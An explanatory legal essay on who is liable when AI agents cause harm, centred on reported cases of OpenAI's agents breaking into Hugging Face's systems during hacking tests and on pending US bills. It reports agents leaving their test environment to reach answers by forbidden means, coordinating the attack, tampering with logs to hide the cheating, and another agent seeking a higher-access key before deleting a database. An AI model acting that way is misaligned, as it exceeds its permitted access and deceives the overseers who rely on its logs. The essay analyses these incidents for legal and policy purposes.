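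Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson more bluntly, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. Bailey also doubted that amending it for agents would help, because such laws are supposed to apply the same way to any technology.

### Does a second break-in prove knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that the first company whose agents broke into somebody else's systems could say it hadn't known they might. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, no company can say that, and one that lets it happen again is at least acting knowingly.

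Kajunju is right that the companies now know agents can do this, but that is different from knowing that an agent is doing it or is about to. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template for their criminal laws, a person knowingly causes a result if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. A person who is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it is reckless.

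Suppose a developer runs 500 hacking tests a year and agents escape in 1% of them. Before any one test, the developer knows of a 1% risk, which is far from practical certainty, but the chance of at least one escape over the year is more than 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Kajunju could say that the developer is therefore practically certain to cause a break-in. Courts have generally resisted this reasoning, because it would also mean that a company that builds motorways intentionally causes deaths. In civil law, an influential summary by the American Law Institute would limit substantial certainty to cases where the defendant knew that harm would come to a particular victim or a small group in one place.

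It also matters when people learned of earlier cases. A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the live systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old transcripts, and two of the three victims had not noticed anything, according to Cohen and colleagues. These incidents may make Anthropic the second company on Kajunju's list, but they do not show that its staff knew at the time what the models were doing.

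Kajunju's argument is much stronger when warnings are specific. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, its responders already knew what agents had done to an internal service. If an employee had then seen an agent trying Hugging Face credentials and let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that the employee knew of the access itself. The public evidence so far does not show that anyone did this.

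Prosecutors can sometimes also prove knowledge through wilful blindness, a doctrine under which courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. The Supreme Court applied it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a company copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without mentioning the copying. The court held that wilfully blind defendants must believe a fact is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. It said that recklessness and negligence are not enough.

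OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitors on the test that led to the break-in. If nobody thought to switch them on, that may have been careless, but it was not wilful blindness. It might well have been wilful blindness if a manager had written "leave them off, I don't want to know what the models are doing". Alston & Bird lists ignored warnings and disabled safety controls among the facts that could make criminal intent easier to prove.

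Knowledge can also be spread across a company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew, so that the bank could not escape liability by dividing up the work. Other courts have been wary of this approach. At OpenAI, different people saw the warning signs of May, June and July. Adding together what they knew makes the company look considerably worse, but it does not establish that the company knew agents were inside Hugging Face unless at least one person knew it.

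Cohen and colleagues advise companies to keep a record each time they decide to reduce safeguards, listing the risks, the containment measures and the names of those who approved the decision. Recklessness means disregarding a known risk. Such a record could prove that a company knew of a danger, so some managers may prefer to write nothing down, but a record of sensible precautions is also good evidence that the company did not disregard the danger.

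### California's hacking law and the autonomy defence

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. Its case relies partly on California's hacking statute, section 502 of the Penal Code. Anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer breaks this law. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

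The words "causes to be accessed" help LASST. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. LASST can avoid that question, because a company that launches thousands of agents and gives them a hacking test can cause an access without carrying it out. The company must still have caused the access knowingly.

LASST offers two ways to show the required state of mind. Its complaint accuses the agents themselves of "knowingly" entering Hugging Face, and OpenAI's employees or officers of causing that entry "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

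The allegation about the agents comes closer to making a model's state of mind part of a legal claim than anything the state authorities have alleged. LASST relies on the agents' written reasoning, in which some described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" and one called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". A court would have to accept that software can know something in the legal sense, that the written reasoning shows what it knew, and that its knowledge counts as OpenAI's. Each step is doubtful. Companies know things through their employees, and the Ninth Circuit has called an AI assistant a tool and not a person under the federal statute. That decision does not bind California's courts on a state law, but they would probably find it persuasive.

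The allegation about employees requires evidence but no new legal theory. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST's complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. Much of what the complaint describes from the weeks before the break-in happened inside OpenAI's network. Staff who knew about that activity had good reason to stop the tests, but they did not necessarily know about Hugging Face.

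LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST argues in its complaint that OpenAI is responsible because it is "both the developer and deployer" of the AI.

This may not supply the missing knowledge. Suppose the furniture retailer's delivery robot takes a short cut across a private garden, and the owner sues under a law against knowingly causing a trespass. Section 1714.46 would stop the retailer from blaming the robot for choosing the route, but the owner would still have to prove that somebody at the retailer knew about the short cut. If the retailer answered that nobody knew, it would be denying something the owner has to prove, not raising a defence.

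LASST could reply that this answer is the banned argument in another form, since the only reason nobody knew is that the agents acted by themselves. A judge might have some sympathy for that reply, because legislators wanted to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming autonomous systems. But they left the word "knowingly" in section 502, and it would mean little if every access by a company's software counted as knowing.

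#### The rest of LASST's case

LASST has another difficulty, because the agents did not break into its computers. Section 502 lets the owner of an affected system sue for damages, but Hugging Face has not done so. LASST therefore sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant rely on a breach of another law if the claimant has lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident.

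California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' group had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI might also argue that explaining AI incidents to regulators is normal work for an organisation like LASST.

The Unfair Competition Law also bans practices that are unfair even if they are lawful, and for this claim LASST does not have to prove that anyone knew about the access. LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly leaves other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions, including the decision to disable safeguards. If the hacking claim fails, this claim could still proceed, and the court would then judge OpenAI's controls.

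LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers, including through agents, so enforcing it would also require proof of knowledge. If agents broke into another company and no one at OpenAI noticed, OpenAI could say that it had not violated the order. An order to monitor every hacking test would be easier to enforce.

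OpenAI accepts that the break-in was a serious incident but calls the suit "completely without merit". No court has yet decided whether the complaint alleges the knowledge that section 502 requires. OpenAI could raise the question early with a demurrer, a request to dismiss a claim because it would fail even if every alleged fact were true.

The California Attorney General's lawsuit, which followed in November, alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting with models (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Such a decision is central to a claim about dangerous testing, even if OpenAI never intended a break-in. Under a hacking statute, however, it proves that OpenAI intended to run a test, not that it intended to enter Hugging Face.

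### The programmer's knowledge

Civil courts have also had to decide what a person knew when a program acted without their involvement. The most useful precedent is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore case about overpriced ether.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017 Quoine forgot to update some login details, so its own software stopped placing orders and few orders were left on the exchange. B2C2's program calculated its prices from other traders' orders. When there were too few, it used a fallback price its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

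At the same time, the exchange's software calculated that some customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough security for their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the only price on offer. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, because the buyers believed they were paying something like the market price and B2C2 knew they were mistaken. But no human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority of the court asked whether the programmer had written the program knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept such a price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. It found that he had not, and that he had chosen the fallback to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. The majority also doubted that the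 buyers had made the kind of mistake that would void a contract, since they had been wrong about how the exchange would work and not about the terms of a contract.

No programmer settles an agent's decisions in advance. Suppose the furniture retailer tells a purchasing agent to find 500 chairs at the best price. A wholesaler's website lists a £400 chair at £4 by mistake, and the agent orders all 500 for £2,000 instead of £200,000. Its log contains the note "probable pricing error, order before they correct it".

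Several people might stand in for the programmer. The developer's engineers trained the model but have never heard of the wholesaler. The vendor's staff wrote the agent's general instructions. The employee who asked for chairs wanted a good price and saw nothing else. On these facts, none of them knew about the mistake, so the wholesaler would probably lose if the court required proof that someone did.

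The answer changes if somebody wanted this kind of result. If the employee had told the agent to look for obviously wrong prices and buy before anyone noticed, the employee would resemble a programmer who set out to exploit mistakes. Not knowing about this wholesaler would hardly matter. General knowledge can therefore be enough when a person designs a system to use it. That does not help Kajunju much, because the AI companies knew that agents might break in but did not design their tests to make the agents do so. The answer also changes if a manager reads the note and lets the order go through.

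Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge in *Quoine*, would not have required proof of what the programmer knew. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades, and concluded that any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. On this approach, the wholesaler could cancel the sale because no sensible buyer would believe that £4 was the intended price of the chair, and a court would not need to decide what the agent's note meant.

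Mance's approach seems better for agents in contract disputes, where the most a buyer usually loses is a bargain. It would be a poor basis for a hacking conviction, because the statute requires intention and this approach would punish people for what they should have realised.

### Fraud and reasonable procedures

British hacking law has a gap similar to the American one. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the accused must intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. The intention need not concern any particular computer, so a developer could not defend itself by saying it had not targeted Hugging Face, but somebody must still have intended unauthorised access. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm through hacking.

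Parliament has gone further with fraud. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation commits an offence under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 if a person associated with it commits fraud to benefit the organisation or its clients. The offence carries an unlimited fine. An organisation is large if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Associated persons include employees, agents in the legal sense, subsidiaries, and others who provide services on the organisation's behalf.

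Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. It must prove this on the balance of probabilities. The government's guidance on these procedures covers leadership, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence, training, and monitoring. Much of a trial could therefore be about the organisation's controls.

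Suppose the furniture retailer is large enough, and a sales manager with a target to meet instructs the sales agent to tell customers that a £150 warranty covers accidental damage, which it does not. The manager commits fraud by dishonestly arranging for false statements to be made for gain. Even if the manager only wanted a bonus, it is enough that the bonus depends on sales that benefit the retailer. The retailer would then have to show, for example, that a second person had to approve changes to the agent's instructions, that it recorded every change, and that somebody regularly compared the agent's claims with the warranty.

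If the agent invents the claim by itself, the retailer has not failed to prevent a fraud, however poor its procedures were, because nobody has committed one. The agent is not a person, so it cannot be an associated person, and it cannot be dishonest in the legal sense. The Competition and Markets Authority could still take action against the retailer for misleading customers, which does not require dishonesty.

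The hardest case is a manager who did not write the false claim but finds out about it. Suppose warranty sales rise by 30%, and the manager reads a few of the agent's conversations to find out why, discovers the false claim, and leaves the agent running. A false statement counts as fraud only if the person making it is dishonest, knows that it is or might be untrue, and intends to make a gain or cause a loss. After reading the conversations, the manager knows that the claim is or might be untrue, and a prosecutor could argue that the manager is now making it through the agent. The defence would answer that failing to correct a machine is not the same as making a statement. The date the manager read the conversations would matter a great deal, and the retailer's logs would probably show it.

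The vendor's staff could also commit the fraud, for instance by designing the agent to exaggerate what warranties cover. Whether the retailer is responsible for them depends on the vendor's role. Under the government's guidance, a business that only provides services to an organisation is not associated with it, so a vendor that just supplies software probably falls outside the offence. A vendor that runs customer service on the retailer's behalf could fall within it, and the retailer would then need to check how the vendor instructs its agents.

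## Is judging controls enough?

Judging companies by their controls can be unfair to careful ones, because a missing control looks obvious once something has gone wrong. It can also be too lenient on companies that write controls down but never test them. If nobody was careless, the victim may get no compensation. If the model itself tends to break rules, the company that deployed it may be unable to contain it.

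### How hindsight changes a verdict

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski told participants about a city that could reduce the risk of a winter flood by paying someone to operate a drawbridge. One group decided in advance whether the city should hire the operator. Another group learned that the city had not hired one and that a flood had followed, then decided whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had the same evidence about past floods and the same rule that the city should act if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

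Only 24% of the first group wanted the operator, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent. A third group also received a warning about hindsight, and 56% of them still found the city negligent. The participants decided alone, while a real jury deliberates, but the furniture retailer should still expect a jury to overestimate how risky its refund agent looked before the agent charged a stranger's card.

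Some of this shift is reasonable, because an accident is evidence about the risk. Suppose that before launch, the agent seemed equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of confusing two accounts in any month. If it confuses them in the first month, the 10% figure becomes ten times as likely as the 1% figure. But negligence depends on what the retailer could have known beforehand, so this evidence should count against the retailer only if proper testing would have revealed the higher risk.

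A standard that existed before the accident helps because the court can then decide a question of fact instead of judging probability. If an industry standard required a cap on every payment key, the court would mainly have to check whether the retailer's key had one. Few such standards exist for agents. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill that would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, a year to write some. They would be voluntary for most organisations, and the bill mainly aims to help companies identify agents on their networks and find out who is behind them, which would give the retailer no guidance on how to limit refunds.

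The retailer can also set its own standard and date it. Suppose it recorded in January that a £5,000 check was not worth buying to prevent an expected loss of £1,000, and attached the test results behind that estimate. A court could then judge the reasoning as it stood in January. It might still decide that the retailer had set its standard too low, as happened to the tugboat owners without radios.

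### Controls that exist only on paper

Written standards create a different problem, because a company can satisfy them with documents. American employers responded to civil rights law by adopting anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

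Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise a similar worry about the EU's AI Act in *Regulating AI Agents*. The Act leaves vendors a lot of discretion and lets industry help write the technical standards, which could weaken the limits on agents. They also argue that occasional checks do not equip regulators to supervise agents and step in when necessary.

The best way to judge a control is by its test results. The retailer could have its software attempt a dummy refund of £201 every night and raise an alarm if the payment goes through. A year of those results would be much better evidence that the £200 limit works than a policy that mentions it.

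Outside auditors can check the tests, but their reliability depends a lot on who pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories reduced pollution.

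The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the most advanced AI models, includes some of these safeguards. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would need a government-licensed verifier that could access unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it within 72 hours. But each developer would hire its own verifier, which was the weak point in Gujarat. The bill would at least require government auditors to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

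Regulators can also penalise untested controls before anyone is hurt. Suppose testing costs the retailer £20,000 a year, and a regulator inspects one company in 50 each year. A company that cares only about money will test if the fine for an untested control is more than £1 million (50 × £20,000). Such a fine is large for a furniture shop, so more frequent inspections with smaller fines would probably be fairer. These penalties also reduce hindsight bias, because the inspector doesn't know whether an accident will follow.

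### When nobody was careless

Suppose the retailer tested its agent properly, capped its payment key and checked account numbers, and the agent still took £2,000 from a stranger in a way nobody could have foreseen. The stranger would lose a negligence claim. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, Arnold (2023) warned that courts may refuse compensation in such cases because they treat a model's unexpected abilities as unforeseeable.

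The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a broader version of this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually do this, but a machine that learns from experience may develop behaviour that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Matthias concluded that its maker and operator cannot fairly be blamed for that behaviour, so society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

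Most of today's agents do not retrain themselves as they work, but the argument still partly applies to them, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.

Critics deny that the gap is inevitable. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that it depends on people's choices, including whether to deploy a machine before anyone understands it well enough to take responsibility for it. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), points out that holding someone responsible involves more than blame. The stranger can still demand an explanation from the retailer and insist that it fix the agent.

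These replies are convincing about blame, because the retailer chose a tool that it knew to be unpredictable, even if it could not predict this particular mistake. The replies do less for the stranger, who may get an apology and see the agent repaired but still be £2,000 poorer. However, the law can require compensation without blame, through strict liability.

### Negligence or strict liability?

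Under either rule, the retailer has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The rules differ in how they treat the harm that remains after every reasonable precaution. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a negligence rule gives companies no reason to consider that harm when they decide how much of an activity to carry out.

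Suppose the agent saves the retailer 50p per refund, but its unavoidable mistakes cost strangers an average of 80p per refund. Under negligence, the retailer keeps the 50p and strangers bear the 80p, so the retailer uses the agent even though it does more harm than good. Under strict liability, the retailer would lose 30p per refund and would go back to clerks. Strangers would also not have to prove what a reasonable retailer would have done, so hindsight would matter less.

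Liu reports that Paul Ohm, the law professor who told senators how poorly hacking law fits agents, urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Ohm limits his proposal to these harms with good reason, since money cannot fully repair them. But the limit would leave out most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026. The owner of a deleted database or a wrongly charged card would still have to prove negligence, and so would Hugging Face, unless its servers counted as critical infrastructure.

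Arnold's wider proposal would also apply strict liability to harm from certain behaviour, such as a model copying itself elsewhere or pursuing its own goals. But courts would have to decide whether an agent had a goal of its own or had merely misunderstood its instructions. Ohm's version is easier to apply because a court only has to establish what kind of harm occurred.

Opponents of strict liability say it would discourage useful products. A developer would pay for all the harm its product causes but collect only part of the benefit, because much of the value goes to customers and the public. An agent that prevents 100 medical errors and causes one could therefore be unprofitable for its developer even though it is very good for patients. This is a serious objection to strict liability for all harms, but a weaker one to Ohm's version, which would cover a hospital agent but not most office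 agents. Liu quotes the opposite view from Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing where Ohm spoke: "if you break it, you pay for it".

Smaller companies complain that they are often closest to the victim, and so the easiest to sue, but have little influence over how a model behaves. Arnold proposes letting victims recover their whole loss from any responsible company, including the developer, and limiting the contract terms developers use to pass liability to their customers. Without such rules, a small clinic could go bankrupt over a fault in somebody else's model, and the patient would still not be compensated.

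Strict liability also works badly if nobody will insure the risk. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $900,000 loss. The expected total loss is $9 million a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set premiums accordingly. If they all come from one faulty update, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $900 million at once.

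The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and the law caps their total liability. A similar scheme could make the worst AI risks insurable, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

### A hazard in the model

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database searched for a key with more access when its login failed. OpenAI's agents broke into another company to find the answers to a test. In both cases, the agents pursued their task by means nobody had allowed. Every product built on a model with this tendency inherits it, and a customer cannot easily train it away.

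Suppose an agent tries a forbidden workaround once in 10,000 tasks. If 1,000 customers each give it 10,000 tasks a month, and their controls stop 95% of the attempts, about 50 attempts a month will succeed. To reduce that to five, all 1,000 customers' controls would have to stop 99.5% of the attempts. The developer could get the same result by making the attempts ten times rarer.

Some models also interfere with the controls. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate hearing that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Liu, Painter said the agents then spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by tampering with logs. A retailer that uses logs to judge its agent should therefore keep them where the agent cannot change them.

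The law can take such a tendency into account without deciding whether a model has a guilty mind. Traditionally, the owner of a dog that bites somebody is strictly liable if the victim proves that the dog tended to bite and that the owner knew it. The court does not have to decide whether the dog knew that biting was wrong.

For a developer, this means treating training and testing as things the company did. If the developer of the refund agent rewarded it for every case it closed, and never checked whose card it had charged, the developer taught the agent that the card did not matter. A court could ask:

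- what behaviour the training rewarded
- whether the developer tested how often the model breaks rules when a task is blocked
- what it did with the results, and what it told customers
- whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

In many American states, anyone who claims that a product's design was defective must show that a safer one was available. OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software could almost eliminate attacks on infrastructure during the test, which is evidence that a safer design was available. A warning to customers is a weaker defence if they can do little about the danger. Anthropic's warning about overeager behaviour would help an engineer who can restrict an agent's keys, but not a shopper with a personal AI assistant.

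Developers could object that this punishes testing, because a company that measures its model's tendency to break rules creates evidence against itself, while one that never tested can plead ignorance. Arnold's answer is a legal duty to test for this tendency. Courts can also hold developers responsible for what a reasonable test would have shown. Neither rule should require a perfect model, because every developer would fail. A tendency that appears once in ten million tasks may be acceptable in a refund agent but not in one that controls a power station.

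### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill that deals directly with how models behave. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

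The Department of Homeland Security would have to make these companies maintain the ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Such an incident occurs when a system:

- sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
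- hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After an incident, the department could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and appeal to a federal court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

Two of these triggers depend on a model's intentions or goals, which current law mostly ignores. The bill uses them to decide when the government may step in, not to find the model guilty. They could still be hard to apply. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test, as OpenAI wanted, but by forbidden means. A company might argue that the goal was therefore intended, although hiding the cheating from monitors would be a separate trigger.

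The bill might not cover the incident that inspired it. It excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the outcome would be uncertain. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu also says that the bill does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

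A shutdown order would limit further damage from a dangerous model. It would be too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds, and the bill gives victims no compensation.

### Other bills in Congress

Other proposals deal with who pays. That question is more urgent because the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflict over it.

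The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about the product and strict liability. A deployer could be liable for misusing or altering a system, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. That would help the furniture retailer unless it had changed the agent substantially, which would make it a developer under the definition in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*.

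Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have also introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to the most detailed account, which is in Chinese, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). "Should have known" is close to negligence, a much lower bar than the intentional access that prosecutors must prove today, and an unusually low one for a crime that Murphy suggests could send executives to prison. The Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not apply to the July attack.

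Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If it became law, it might help Hugging Face more than the stranger, who would usually do better to sue the retailer.

| Bill | Main target | Penalty or remedy | Status in late 2026 |
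|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act** (H.R. 9917) | Companies that offer the costliest models | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | House Homeland Security Committee |
| **FRONTIER Act** (H.R. 9925) | Developers of the most advanced models | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Introduced in the House; sponsor has outlined changes |
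| **AI Agent Accountability Act** | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Criminal penalties and civil liability | Introduced in the Senate |
| **AI LEAD Act** (S. 2937) | Developers, and sometimes deployers | Compensation for victims | Referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| **CLAIM Act** | Developers | Easier lawsuits for victims | Draft |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then. If it lapses, Lieu will be well placed to reintroduce it, because Democrats take control of the House in January and have elected Lieu to chair their caucus. The liability bills may be harder to pass. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and President Trump could veto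 whatever Congress passes.
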